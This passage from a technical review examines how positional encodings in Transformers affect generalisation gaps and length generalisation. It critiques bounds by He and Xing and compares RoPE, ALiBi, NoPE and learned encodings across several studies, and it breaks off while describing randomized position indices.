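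Each query has a length of about √d. If they all pointed the same way, the sum would have a length of about m√d, but random signs make most of it cancel and leave about √(md). Dividing by m gives the full bound:

Rad(with P) ≲ L_f √(rD log(t/r)) / √(mt) + C_PE √d / √m

Ignoring the logarithm, prompts four times as long halve the first term but leave the second unchanged, because it does not contain t. He and Xing conclude that for sufficiently long prompts, the encoding is what limits generalisation. More training prompts reduce both terms. In their experiment, with 309 prompts and five-dimensional inputs, the second term is about 0.13 C_PE. Their separate theorems on adversarial attacks start from the same decomposition.

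### The measured gaps

He and Xing generated 10,300 regression tasks and split them into 309 for training and 9,991 for validation, following the sample sizes in Trauger and Tewari's experiment. Each training task supplied one fixed prompt. The inputs had five dimensions and the model had an embedding width of 1,024. They trained it for 3,000 passes over the full training set and averaged the results over six random seeds. They multiplied the encoding's usual starting values by 25 to make its vectors about as large as the content embeddings.

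| Examples in the prompt (t) | Gap without encoding | Gap with trainable encoding | Increase | Gap with RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6149 | 2.0100 | 24% | 1.5722 |
| 7 | 1.9030 | 2.0314 | 7% | 1.9081 |
| 8 | 1.7055 | 2.1100 | 24% | 1.7434 |
| 9 | 1.7111 | 1.8812 | 10% | 1.7406 |
| 10 | 1.4730 | 1.7571 | 19% | 1.5002 |
| 12 | 1.1331 | 1.2565 | 11% | 1.2060 |
| 15 | 1.0547 | 1.2176 | 15% | 1.0804 |
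| 20 | 0.8362 | 0.9379 | 12% | 0.9969 |
| 25 | 0.8601 | 0.9817 | 14% | 0.8666 |
| 30 | 0.6845 | 0.8126 | 19% | 0.6610 |

The trainable encoding has the larger gap at all ten prompt lengths. If trainability had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 times, so the difference is probably real in this setting. From t = 12 onwards, the absolute difference stays between 0.10 and 0.16 with no clear trend, which is consistent with an extra term that doesn't depend on t. The differences are more erratic at shorter lengths, which He and Xing relate to double descent, a peak in test error that can occur when the number of examples is close to the number of unknown weights.

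Since RoPE has no trained position parameters, He and Xing predicted that its generalisation gap would be close to that of the model without an encoding. It is within 7% of that model's gap at nine of the ten lengths, but at t = 20 it is 19% larger and also exceeds the gap of the trainable encoding. He and Xing treat this value as an outlier. It still suggests that the measurements are noisy, because this unpredicted difference is as large as most of the increases for the trainable encoding.

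The models were also poor at the task. The average of y² is 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 1 on both training and new prompts, and almost no gap. Training error cannot be negative, so a gap above 1 means that the error on new prompts is also above 1. For every t up to 15, all three kinds of model therefore did worse on new prompts than always predicting zero. Even at t = 30, the error without an encoding was at least 0.68, whereas least squares would make no error. The comparison is mainly between models that have overfitted 309 prompts to different degrees, and it may not apply to models that have learned to do regression in context.

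### How much the argument proves

One part of the argument holds without any assumption about the task. Training could set P to zero, so every function available without the encoding is also available with it, provided the limits on the other weights are the same. A maximum over a larger class cannot be smaller. Together with the decomposition, this gives

Rad(without P) ≤ Rad(with P) ≤ Rad(without P) + Rad(bias)

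The true increase in complexity therefore lies between zero and the extra term. He and Xing wrongly treat the difference between the two upper bounds as the increase itself. Even a proven increase in complexity would not show that the trained model has a larger generalisation gap, because complexity only limits how large the gap can be.

The size of the extra term also depends on an assumption. He and Xing assume that a constant C_PE exists and does not depend on t. They do not calculate it from the size of P or the number of its entries. Their conclusion that longer prompts cannot reduce the extra term follows directly from this assumption. The assumption could fail, for example, if attention averaged over more examples as prompts grew and so diluted the effect of each position vector.

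The calculation also uses a single Δw for all prompts. Each prompt has its own μ and therefore its own effective weights, so the change due to the encoding may also differ between prompts. If it could vary freely, each Δw could align with its own query and the signed terms would no longer cancel. The complexity could then reach about C_PE √d, which does not shrink as training prompts are added. He and Xing also set aside the non-linear part of the encoding's effect as lower-order, but they only show that it stays below a constant that does not shrink with t or m, so it could be larger than the terms they keep.

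Their explanation for RoPE has a related gap. They argue that its bias term vanishes because the rotation is fixed, and a class with a single function does have zero complexity. But the difference between a model with RoPE and the same model without it depends on the trained query and key matrices, so it is a class of many functions, whose complexity need not be zero. The class of models with RoPE could have higher or lower complexity than the class without an encoding, because neither has to contain the other.

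The derivation of the first term has a more serious problem. For the diameter D_t to shrink with t, He and Xing assume that the map from parameters to effective weights is inverse-Lipschitz:

distance between parameters ≤ L_G × distance between effective weights

If two sets of parameters produce the same effective weights, the right-hand side is zero, so the two sets would have to be identical and the map one-to-one. In the experiment, the map goes from D = 5 × 1,024 + 1,024² = 1,053,696 parameters to five weights. No continuous map from an open region of a space with that many dimensions to a five-dimensional space can be one-to-one.

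The architecture provides counterexamples to the inequality. Without P, the attention scores depend on W_QK only through the product W_in W_QK W_inᵀ. Each row of X holds five inputs and one output, so this product is a 6 × 6 matrix with 36 entries. W_QK has 1,048,576 entries, so it can change in many ways without changing the product or any prediction. He and Xing's justification shows that one can choose suitable parameters for each effective weight vector, and that this choice varies smoothly. This establishes the inequality on a five-dimensional slice of the parameter space, but not on the whole region. The region is also defined to include every W_QK within a fixed distance of a reference matrix, so its diameter cannot shrink with t.

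The measured gaps shrink as t grows. Without an encoding, the gap falls by 40% between t = 12 and t = 30, close to the 37% that a rate of 1/√t would give. The derivation fails, so this agreement does not confirm it, and there are simpler reasons to expect some decline, such as the extra information about μ in a longer prompt. The decomposition that produces the extra term does not depend on the inverse-Lipschitz assumption, so the failure does not affect it.

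### Other explanations for the larger gap

He and Xing attribute the larger gap to the parameters that a trainable encoding adds, but P is small compared with the rest of the model. At t = 30, P has 31 × 1,024 = 31,744 entries, about 3% of D. Adding these to D would raise √D by 1.5%, while the measured gap rose by 19%. At t = 6, P adds less than 1% to D, and the gap rose by 24%. The extra term in the theorem also does not contain the number of entries in P.

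A more plausible explanation is that the encoding lets the model use the order of the examples, which does not affect the correct answer here. Without P, the model must give the same prediction for all 720 possible orders of six examples. Adding P removes this restriction, so the model can memorise individual prompts by exploiting accidental patterns, such as an unusually large input in third place. If this is the main cause, the result should apply to tasks where order is irrelevant, but there is no reason to expect it where order matters.

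The encoding's random starting values may also contribute to the gap. He and Xing used the Adam optimiser, which typically moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At their learning rate of 0.00001, 3,000 steps would typically move a parameter by at most about 0.03. They had scaled up the encoding to match the content embeddings, whose entries were probably much larger than this, so the encoding probably stayed close to its starting values. If so, the experiment mostly measured the effect of adding random vectors to the input, not the effect of training them.

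Two further comparisons would help to separate these explanations. Freezing the same random position vectors would show whether training them matters, and replacing them with an equal number of parameters that carry no position information would show whether the parameter count matters. RoPE cannot replace either control because, besides not being trainable, it does not enter the values as P does.

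### The size of the encoding

Li (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models*, gives bounds in which trainability has no cost of its own. For m training examples, they have the form

complexity ≈ L_trans (B_x + size of the encoding) / √m

where L_trans limits how fast the model's output can change with its input and B_x limits the length of the token embeddings. For sinusoidal vectors with d entries, Li uses a size of √d. For learned vectors, the size is whatever limit B_p training respects. With 64 entries, a learned encoding whose vectors are shorter than 8 therefore has a lower bound than a sinusoidal one. Li recommends weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to keep learned encodings small.

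Li does not derive these formulas in full, so they are best read as a hypothesis about which quantities matter. Limiting how fast functions change is not enough to give a rate of 1/√m, because with high-dimensional inputs, training examples can be so far apart that slowly changing functions still match almost any pattern of signs. The proof would need a cover of the model's weights, for which Li refers to a standard argument. A learned position table adds weights to that cover, but the formula for learned encodings has no term for them. For ALiBi, Li adds the largest distance penalty to the length of the token embeddings, although the penalty affects only the attention scores.

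Li's experiment uses only fixed encodings, so it does not compare them with learned ones. It trains a two-layer model to compute running sums with four encodings: sinusoidal vectors, ALiBi, and two new schemes based on wavelets and Legendre polynomials. On new sequences of the training length, all four had nearly the same squared error, between 0.0021 and 0.0024.

*Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* (Ito, Cocchi and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that size matters, at least at the start of training. The main task resembles a small Sudoku. A 4 × 4 grid is partly filled with four symbols, each of which may appear only once in every row and column, and the model must work out the symbol in a marked square. The model receives the grid as a sequence of 16 tokens, so it needs position information to know which squares share a row or column.

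Ito and colleagues trained four-layer models on 8,000 puzzles and tested them on puzzles chosen to be unlike any in the training set. They drew the starting values of the learned encoding from a Gaussian distribution with scale σ, and varied only σ between runs. The table gives averages over 15 seeds for models trained without weight decay.

| Encoding | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
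|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sinusoidal, by row and column | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3 |
| Learned, σ = 0.2 | 100% | 95.6% | 4.4 |
| Learned, σ = 1 | 100% | 89.4% | 10.6 |
| Learned, σ = 2 | 100% | 37.7% | 62.3 |
| Shaw and colleagues' relative vectors | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| RoPE | 100% | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| Fixed sinusoidal, by place in the sequence | 99.9% | 78.1% | 21.8 |
| None, without a causal mask | 50.9% | 33.4% | 17.5 |

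The three learned encodings have the same architecture and number of parameters, yet their generalisation gaps range from 4.4 to 62.3 points. A Rademacher bound for the whole class cannot explain this difference, because it depends on which functions the class contains and not on where training starts. A bound based on the size of the trained weights might explain some of it.

Ito and colleagues base their explanation on earlier theory about simpler networks. Networks that start with large weights tend to memorise their training examples without developing an organised internal representation, while small initial weights encourage them to learn the structure of the task. The learned vectors support this explanation. Ito and colleagues rotated these vectors to allow for the arbitrary order of their entries, then measured their distance from the fixed row-and-column encoding. Across values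 of σ, the closer the learned vectors were to that encoding, the better the model performed on new puzzles, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between distance and accuracy.

Reducing σ to 0.01 lowered accuracy on new puzzles to 58.8% with Adam, but accuracy was 88.5% with plain gradient descent, so the best scale depends on the optimiser. Weight decay made the choice of scale less critical. It raised validation accuracy to 99.5% for σ = 0.2 and 99.3% for σ = 1, but only to 58.6% for σ = 2.

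He and Xing enlarged their initial encoding by a factor of 25. The two values of σ are not directly comparable, because the models differ in width and in the size of their content embeddings, but the puzzle results make it quite possible that a smaller starting scale would have reduced the gap in the regression experiment or removed the difference between the models.

### Tasks in which position carries information

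The puzzle results also reverse the ranking in He and Xing's experiment. When initialised at a small scale, the trainable encoding had a smaller gap than RoPE, the ordinary sinusoidal encoding and the model with no encoding. The model with no encoding could not fit its training data. When Ito and colleagues added weight decay, a causal model with no encoding reached 99.9% accuracy in training but solved only 35.2% of new puzzles, a gap of almost 65 points. The gap for the learned encoding at σ = 0.2 was less than one point. The freedom to use position helped here because the puzzle's rule depends on position.

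The same pattern appeared with real data. Ito and colleagues trained models on brain scans from 70 people and tested them on scans from 30 others. Each of 360 brain regions was a token, and the models had to predict hidden values from the activity of other regions. Learned encodings with small starting values had the lowest error in both groups, ahead of RoPE and the sinusoidal and relative encodings. Regions that belong to the same functional network can lie far apart in the brain, and their order in the model's input is arbitrary, so an encoding based on that order carries little information about which regions work together.

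In *What Improves the Generalization of Graph Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found a theoretical benefit from positional encoding in graph Transformers, which process networks of linked nodes. They studied a shallow model with one attention layer and a relative positional encoding, which describes where nodes stand in relation to one another. In their data, some nodes determine the correct labels and others are irrelevant. They calculated how many labelled examples the model needs to reach a given error when trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small batches of data. In this setting, attention and the positional encoding improve generalisation by concentrating the attention weights on a few nodes within what the paper calls the core neighbourhood.

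This analysis differs from He and Xing's in both task and method. It examines the model that training produces, whereas their Rademacher bound covers every model in the class. An encoding can enlarge the class and still lead training to a better model. The analysis's conclusion depends on its assumption that a node's neighbourhood helps to identify the relevant information.

*Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) makes attention depend on position alone. Queries and keys are computed only from fixed position vectors, while the values still come from the data. The query and key matrices remain trainable, so the model learns which positions should exchange information, but that pattern is the same for every input. With ordinary attention, the bound on the generalisation gap includes the size of the query and key matrices raised to a power that grows with the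 number of layers. Making attention depend only on position removes that factor.

But the restricted model may need more layers, which can cancel the advantage. To find the smallest of n numbers, it can compare them in pairs, then compare the smaller numbers from each pair, and so on. This takes about log₂ n layers, or three for eight numbers. Ordinary attention can approximate the answer in one layer by giving most of its weight to the smallest number, but how accurate this is depends on the size of the numbers.

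Back de Luca and colleagues trained positional and ordinary models on five tasks, including sorting and cumulative sums, with numbers between −2 and 2, then tested them on wider ranges. As the range widened, the positional model's errors grew much less than the ordinary model's. Replacing the ordinary model's absolute encoding with RoPE made no significant difference. The test shows that relying more heavily on position can improve performance on unfamiliar values when a task can be solved by always combining the same positions. It does not measure the generalisation gap, because the new data come from a different distribution. It also gives no evidence about whether training the position vectors widens the gap, because they were fixed.

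Positional attention lost its advantage when the relevant positions depended on the content. In one such task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol, read the symbol after it, and repeat the search with that symbol up to three times. With three layers, ordinary attention reached almost zero error on new sequences like those in training. Positional attention generally did worse and needed more layers to approach the same accuracy. It also performed poorly on sequences of symbols it had not seen in training.

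## Inputs longer than those seen in training

The generalisation gaps in the last section are between training and test inputs of the same length. When test inputs are longer than those in training, some tokens occupy unseen positions, some pairs of tokens are further apart than any pair in training, and each query divides its attention among more keys. Each of these changes can cause errors by itself, so an encoding that handles one may still fail because of another.

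### Untrained position vectors

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) used a small copying task to isolate the failure of learned absolute encodings. The model reads random tokens from a vocabulary of 20 and must output the token K places before the last one. They trained models with one layer and one head on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 48. With K = 1, the model with a learned absolute encoding had 100% accuracy within the training range and about 7% beyond it, where guessing would give 5%. The rotary model's accuracy fell slowly, from 100% at length 12 to 83% at length 48.

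In their proof, the absolute model fails because some position vectors are untrained. If training inputs stop at 16 tokens, the vector for position 30 never enters the calculation, so its gradient is zero at every step. It keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay, and either way it holds no information about the task. Once the input is more than K tokens longer than the training limit, the position vectors of the query and the correct token are both untrained. The head then tends to attend to a position inside the training range that stays the same as the input grows.

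Changing the amount of weight decay did not help. Three repairs made after training also failed: interpolating the table, reusing the last trained vector for every later position, and rescaling the indices to fit the trained range. Randomising the indices during training does help, because it trains the later rows of the table too.

The same pattern appeared in two-layer, four-head models that had to copy the token three places back at every position. The rotary model stayed at 100% accuracy up to length 48, while the absolute model fell to 37%. A third of the positions in a 48-token input are among the first 16, so 37% is roughly the score of a model that copies correctly at positions seen in training and guesses at the rest.

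### Distances beyond the training range

Rotary encoding can be computed for any position, so it isn't limited by the size of an embedding table. Its attention scores don't change when the query and key shift by the same amount, but this doesn't ensure suitable scores at distances longer than those seen in training. A token at one of these new distances may score higher than the token at the correct distance.

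Suppose a head has a single pair of numbers that turns by 30 degrees per token, and it has learned to attend two places back. A full turn takes 12 tokens, so the same key scores equally well 14 places back. If no training input has more than 12 tokens, this ambiguity causes errors only on longer inputs.

Real heads have many pairs that turn at different speeds, which makes such ties less likely. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the rotations of conventional RoPE never repeat in exact arithmetic. Still, the pairs have to work together. If they all peak at the correct distance, their contributions add up there and partly cancel elsewhere. Singh and colleagues calculated that with equal weights on all pairs, the score at distances four or more tokens from the target reaches at most 67% to 79% of its peak, depending on the range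 of speeds.

Many other score curves fit the training distances equally well, so it matters which one training selects. Training's preference for one solution among many that fit is called implicit bias. In the rotary models of Singh and colleagues, training selected a curve of the useful kind. The keys shared a common direction, and so did the queries. For K = 3, these directions accounted for 80% of the squared length of the keys and 86% of that of the queries, compared with 1.6% for vectors without a shared direction. The queries' direction was rotated relative to the keys' direction by roughly the amount needed to put the peak three places back.

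This behaviour disappeared without the softmax. A rotary model then scored 96% within the training range but 7% at length 48, because it had learned a curve that fitted the 16 distances seen in training but not the others. Shift invariance is therefore not enough for length generalisation. Singh and colleagues show that a curve with its highest possible peak at the target requires the shared direction, but they do not establish whether gradient descent always finds it.

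### Attention spread over more tokens

Even if the correct token keeps the highest score, its weight falls as the input grows, because the softmax divides by a sum with more terms. This effect is called attention dilution. Suppose the target has a score of 4 and every other token has a score of 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the target's weight in an input of n tokens is

54.6 / (54.6 + n − 1)

| Tokens in the input | Target's weight | Target's weight with log n scaling |
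|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 48 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

At 1,024 tokens, 95% of the output comes from irrelevant tokens, although the target still has the largest single weight. The prediction may still be correct if the irrelevant values largely cancel, but it becomes less reliable.

Singh and colleagues measured this decline in their rotary models. For K = 3, the target's weight closely followed 1 / (1 + 0.0096(n − 1)), which gives 0.87 at length 16 and 0.69 at length 48. When they divided the same width among four heads, the highest weight at length 48 fell to 0.30 because each head had fewer rotating pairs for singling out a distance. The weight fell even faster in a model with a T5-style bias, which uses the same bias value for all long distances. That model's accuracy fell from 100% to 44%, while RoPE's stayed at 100%.

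ALiBi limits the dilution of attention by penalising distance. With a slope of 1/2 and equal content scores, the exponentiated scores of all tokens add up to at most 2.54 times that of the current token, however long the input is. However, distant tokens have almost no influence on a head with this slope.

Another remedy is to multiply all scores by the logarithm of the input length, as the language model Qwen does. The last column of the table applies this to the example, scaled so that the target's score is still 4 at length 16. At length 256 the score is 8, and the target's advantage has grown faster than the number of competitors.

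Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, used this scaling in single-layer models and still found a problem. They trained on inputs of up to 51 symbols and tested at about ten times that length. A model that had to return the first symbol was 100% accurate, but one that had to return the symbol at a requested position k was only 59.6% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The second model encoded each position as its number and the square of that number, and the attention score had to peak at k for every possible k. A small error in the weights, multiplied by k², could move the peak to the wrong token.

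Zhu and Chiang also calculated what share of weight settings within a fixed range solve each task exactly. For the first-symbol task, this share does not shrink as the input length n grows. For the requested-position task, it falls as 1/n³, so doubling the length makes exact solutions about eight times rarer. Modifying the model so that its largest error no longer grew with length slowed this decline to 1/n and raised accuracy to 85.1%. Longer inputs can therefore require more precise weights even when dilution is controlled.

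### Early results with ALiBi and without an encoding

Press and colleagues designed ALiBi in 2021 so that a model trained on short inputs could handle longer ones. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on inputs of 1,024 tokens, had the same perplexity on inputs of 2,048 tokens as a sinusoidal model trained at that length. It also trained 11% faster and used 11% less memory. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes ALiBi extrapolating from about 1,000 tokens to more than 8,000 and gives this as the reason the MPT and BLOOM model families adopted it.

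A model can keep its perplexity low on longer inputs while ignoring most of the added text, because nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. In ALiBi with eight heads, for example, even the shallowest slope multiplies the attention weight of a token 1,000 places back by about 0.02.

Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) compared causal models with absolute vectors, T5's bias, ALiBi, RoPE and no encoding on copying, addition and sorting tasks, where ignoring distant tokens leads to wrong answers. The models without an encoding did best overall, which was surprising because most research at the time aimed to design better encodings. Their absolute encoding was sinusoidal, so the ranking does not include learned tables, which fail most abruptly.

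### Which rules transfer

Whether an encoding can extrapolate depends on the rule the task requires. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, made this precise for a single causal head whose attention depends only on position. A task tells the head which earlier position each token should attend to, such as the previous token or the first one. Their measure, α_L, predicts whether the head will still attend correctly at length L. They compute it in three steps:

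1. Fit the head's position scores to the required pattern at a short length, 20 in their experiments. This step adjusts only the weights that act on the encoding and does not train a Transformer.
2. Apply the same weights to an input of length L.
3. Count the share of the new positions at which the highest score falls on the correct token. This share is α_L.

If the head is correct at the short length and α_L is 1, it is correct at length L. The causal mask makes this easy to prove, because tokens added at the end cannot change the attention of earlier tokens.

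For relative encodings whose score curves have a single highest peak, Han and colleagues prove that α_L approaches 1 as inputs grow if and only if nearly all new positions require attention at the same distance and the encoding can put its peak there while still solving the short inputs. Attending to the token five places back meets this condition, but copying the first half of an input into the second does not, because the peak stays at one distance while the correct token moves from 10 places back in an input of 20 tokens to 30 places back in an input of 60.

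With learned absolute position vectors, by contrast, a head can attend to the first token at any input length, because that token's position vector is always trained. However, the head cannot attend to the previous token once that token lies beyond the trained range.

Han and colleagues compared these predictions with the results of small Transformers trained on inputs of up to 20 tokens and tested on inputs of 30 to 80. They took 2,625 measurements, one for each combination of five encodings, seven tasks, five test lengths, five random seeds and three model sizes. The table shows α_L at length 60 next to the trained models' accuracy on longer inputs. Guessing among the 12 possible tokens would score about 8%.

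| Encoding and task | α_L | One layer, one head | Two layers, four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, five places back | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |
| RoPE, previous token | 1.00 | 87% | 85% |
| RoPE, copying | 0.00 | 10% | 14% |
| Learned absolute, first token | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned absolute, previous token | 0.00 | 8% | 8% |
| Sinusoidal, three places back | 0.25 | 22% | 11% |
| ALiBi, previous token | 0.00 | 18% | 100% |
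| NoPE, first token | 0.00 | 16% | 100% |

In the models with one layer and one head, α_L perfectly separated the six combinations of encoding and task that reached at least 50% accuracy on longer inputs from the 29 that did not. It was 1 for all six and at most 0.36 for the rest. However, a simple rule works about as well. Relative encodings generalise to longer inputs when the task depends on fixed distances, and absolute encodings do so when it depends on fixed positions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that α_L mainly helps to explain this rule.

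The sinusoidal result shows that training may not learn a pattern even when the encoding can represent it. Some weights make a sinusoidal head attend three positions back at every length, but training on short inputs does not find them.

The last two rows show the limits of the theory. ALiBi and NoPE models with more layers and heads solved tasks that should be impossible according to α_L, because they could also use the content of tokens. In these larger models, a high α_L was still a good sign, but a low α_L was a poor predictor of failure.

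Content may also explain why the two studies disagree about one-head ALiBi models. Han and colleagues' model scored 18% on the previous-token task, while Singh and colleagues' scored about 97% on theirs. ALiBi penalises the current token least, so the head must use content to avoid attending to it. That may have been easier in Singh and colleagues' task, which had a larger vocabulary and required a prediction only at the last position. When the target was two places back, Singh and colleagues' ALiBi model also failed, scoring 11% to 13%.

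### Nine encodings tested to eight times the training length

These studies use tasks in which position alone identifies the answer. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) covered a wider range of tasks, including logic, counting, retrieval, arithmetic and graphs. They trained each model on problems of sizes 8 to 32 and tested it on sizes up to 256. For each task, they combined nine encodings with three model sizes, giving 27 causal configurations, and ran each with five random seeds. The encodings included sinusoidal, rotary and several relative schemes, and NoPE with and without a special start token, but no learned absolute table.

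A task counted as solved if at least one of 135 trained models scored 90% or more at every test size, with scores on most tasks adjusted for guessing. Even by this generous criterion, only six of the 16 task groups compared with theoretical predictions passed. No model solved binary addition or parity (deciding whether the number of ones is odd).

Different tasks needed different encodings:

- Sinusoidal vectors worked for returning the symbol at a requested position. The request always referred to one of the first 20 positions, so longer inputs added tokens but no new addresses.
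- Relative encodings worked for finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and returning the symbol after it. Five of the 27 configurations solved this task.
- NoPE with a start token worked for tracking balanced brackets of one type and unlimited depth. Only one configuration succeeded, with one of its five seeds.

The first two results fit the division between absolute and relative rules. The bracket task needs neither kind, because a model can solve it by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets so far. Attention with equal weights gives the proportion of each, and it works the same way on longer inputs. Only one seed succeeded, which shows that training can be unreliable even when a simple solution exists.

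The theories that Altabaa and colleagues tested do not explain these effects of the encoding. Most describe which tasks a Transformer can represent, not which solution it will learn in training.

### New distances in an input of fixed length

A longer input usually contains both positions and distances that the model did not see in training. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separated the two by keeping the context at 256 tokens. The model had to copy 10 tokens after a delay. The delay between the original and the copy was 15 to 25 tokens in training, but could be shorter or longer in testing. In a selective version of the task, the model copied only the even numbers.

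The three causal models, which used RoPE, ALiBi and no positional encoding (NoPE), were all accurate at the trained delays. At unfamiliar delays, NoPE did best in most cases and RoPE did worst. The input was no longer than in training, so the models had trouble with the distances themselves, not with unfamiliar positions or extra tokens.

A likely reason is that the attention score for a match between two tokens in the first layer of a NoPE model does not depend on the distance between them. In a rotary model, the score varies with distance, and training constrains that variation only at distances where the match was useful. A rotary model that attends to the original tokens by content may therefore fail to do so when they move.

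When Nevermann and Gros widened the range of trained delays in steps from 0–5 to 0–50, total accuracy at longer delays rose, but less than proportionally to the range.

### The disagreement over RoPE and NoPE

Despite its wide use, RoPE did worse than NoPE in the tests of Kazemnejad and colleagues and of Nevermann and Gros. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about RoPE in *Extrapolation by Association*. They trained a six-layer causal model on two or more related tasks at once, with longer examples for one than for the other. For instance, they combined ordinary addition of up to 16 digits with a simplified version, which ignores carries, of up to 32. Models trained on ordinary addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, but joint training often extended their ability towards 32. An unrelated second task of the same length did not help. Removing RoPE weakened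 the transfer between related tasks in most task groups.

The two positions are easier to reconcile given that Cai and colleagues' result concerns whether a skill can transfer from one task to another within the range of lengths seen in training, while Kazemnejad and colleagues tested lengths that no task had covered. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the second task had trained the model on inputs of up to 32 digits, so training included the rotation angles at those lengths. Accuracy stayed low beyond the longest length in either task. Cai and colleagues describe the two findings as orthogonal.

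The ranking of encodings also depends on the distances that a task requires. RoPE extrapolates well in the experiments of Singh and Han and their colleagues, where the correct token stays at a trained distance, but badly in Nevermann and Gros's task, where it moves to an untrained distance. Jerad and colleagues found both effects in one study, in which they varied the constant that sets RoPE's range of rotation speeds and compared the longest inputs that models classified perfectly. On a task that depends on the immediately preceding symbol, RoPE did better than NoPE at six of seven values of the constant. It did worse at all seven on a task that requires access to earlier symbols at any distance, and on one that combines the two. They conclude that conventional RoPE acts like a bias towards nearby tokens, which can hinder the model when the relevant information is far back.

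Nevermann and Gros also trained their two copying tasks together, but their results were nearly the opposite of Cai and colleagues'. Joint training mostly reduced RoPE's accuracy at unfamiliar delays, while ALiBi and NoPE mostly benefited at moderately unfamiliar delays. The training ranges may explain the difference. Cai and colleagues' longer task also included short examples, so the model was trained on both tasks at the same lengths and could learn to treat them alike. Nevermann and Gros gave one task delays of 15 to 25 and the other delays of 25 to 35, which may have led the model to tie each task to its own distances. Neither study tested this explanation.

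The measures differ too. Cai and colleagues summarise transfer as the difference in accuracy between the two tasks, averaged over lengths, so scores of 30% and 35% count as better transfer than scores of 80% and 100%. They also require the whole output to be correct, whereas Nevermann and Gros score each token separately and supply the correct earlier tokens, so that one mistake does not lead to others. Random variation adds uncertainty, since Cai and colleagues' five seeds gave noticeably different results with the same data, and accuracy at the longer lengths fluctuated during training.

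All these comparisons between RoPE and NoPE use a causal mask, so the mask does not explain the disagreement. For the same reason, the good results for NoPE apply only to causal models, unless order is irrelevant to the task.

For causal models, the evidence favours RoPE when the important distances between tokens occur in training and NoPE when they do not, at least in small models and artificial tasks. Large models that use RoPE also lose accuracy beyond their training length, so developers use the context-extension methods described in the next section.

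### What the formal bounds cover

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) derived bounds that also cover longer inputs, unlike those in the previous section. Their theorem applies to causal Transformers, in which each token attends only to earlier ones, with fixed numerical precision and no positional encoding.

The argument treats such a model as a machine with finitely many internal states. Tokens stay in the context once they enter it, so the machine never returns to a state it has left and can change state only a limited number of times. The same holds for a machine that compares the trained model with the correct function and records whether they have ever disagreed. If this second machine can change state at most C times, any disagreement must show up on some input of at most C tokens. So if the model and the function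 agree on all inputs up to length C, they agree on all inputs.

In practice, training covers only a sample of the possible inputs. Suppose the inputs are random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of size s. For N training examples, the bound on the error at any greater length has the form

error ≤ constant / (N × a)

where a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a success probability of 1/s. The constant depends on the sizes of the models and on the confidence required.

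With two symbols and C = 20, a is about one in a million at K = 20, because every trial must succeed, and about 0.56 at K = 40. Doubling the training length therefore reduces the number of examples that the bound requires by a factor of almost 600,000. Doubling it again at most halves the requirement, since a cannot exceed 1. In an experiment on one artificial language, Henry and colleagues also found that a few long examples could work better than many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

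The guarantee is hard to apply to real models. Henry and colleagues prove that any value of C that holds in general must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the number format can represent, and a 16-bit format can represent up to 65,536. They also assume that the learner fits the training data perfectly and chooses among suitable weights in an idealised way, which ordinary training may not do.

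This argument does not cover learned absolute encodings, because each new position brings new parameters. Two models can have identical weights and identical position vectors up to position C, but different vectors at position C + 1. They agree on every input up to length C but may disagree on inputs of length C + 1, and no amount of data at the shorter lengths can rule this out. Han and colleagues prove that if the vectors beyond the training range are random and the correct token is one of several at those positions, a head fitted to the trained positions finds it no more often than chance.

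*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* gives a guarantee of length generalisation that extends to learned absolute encodings, but only for an idealised learner that selects the simplest model consistent with all inputs up to some length. The guarantee does not specify how long those inputs must be, and gradient descent need not arrive at the same model.

Conventional RoPE is also difficult to include because its rotations never repeat, so a fixed, finite set of states cannot describe them at every length. Jerad and colleagues obtained an exact description for a variant in which every rotation repeats after a whole number of tokens. This variant can, for example, track whether a position is odd or even at any length. In their experiments, models with suitable repeating rotations recognised longer strings of even length, while conventional RoPE failed at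 every value of the constant they tried. For conventional RoPE, their theory shows only that a head can look back a fixed number of tokens as long as the gap between the best score and the others stays large enough for the model's numerical precision.

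## Training with varied or removed positions

Longer inputs cause errors partly because they contain positions and distances that were absent from the model's training. Training on longer inputs would supply them, but the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length. Keeping the inputs short and varying their position indices takes less computation. If "dog" has index 80 in one training step and 550 in another, the model can't learn a rule that depends on either number. It has to use something that stays the same, such as the order of the tokens. Other methods rescale a model's positions after its main training, or remove its positional encoding.

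None of the papers that introduced these methods tested the resulting models under adversarial attack. Training with varied positions may not help against attacks that change the input's content but not its positions.

### Random position indices

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, trained on inputs of up to 40 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 500. Each training step assigned the indices as follows:

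1. Choose a length n between 1 and 40 at random.
2. Draw n different whole numbers between 1 and 2,048.
3. Sort them and give them to the tokens in that order.

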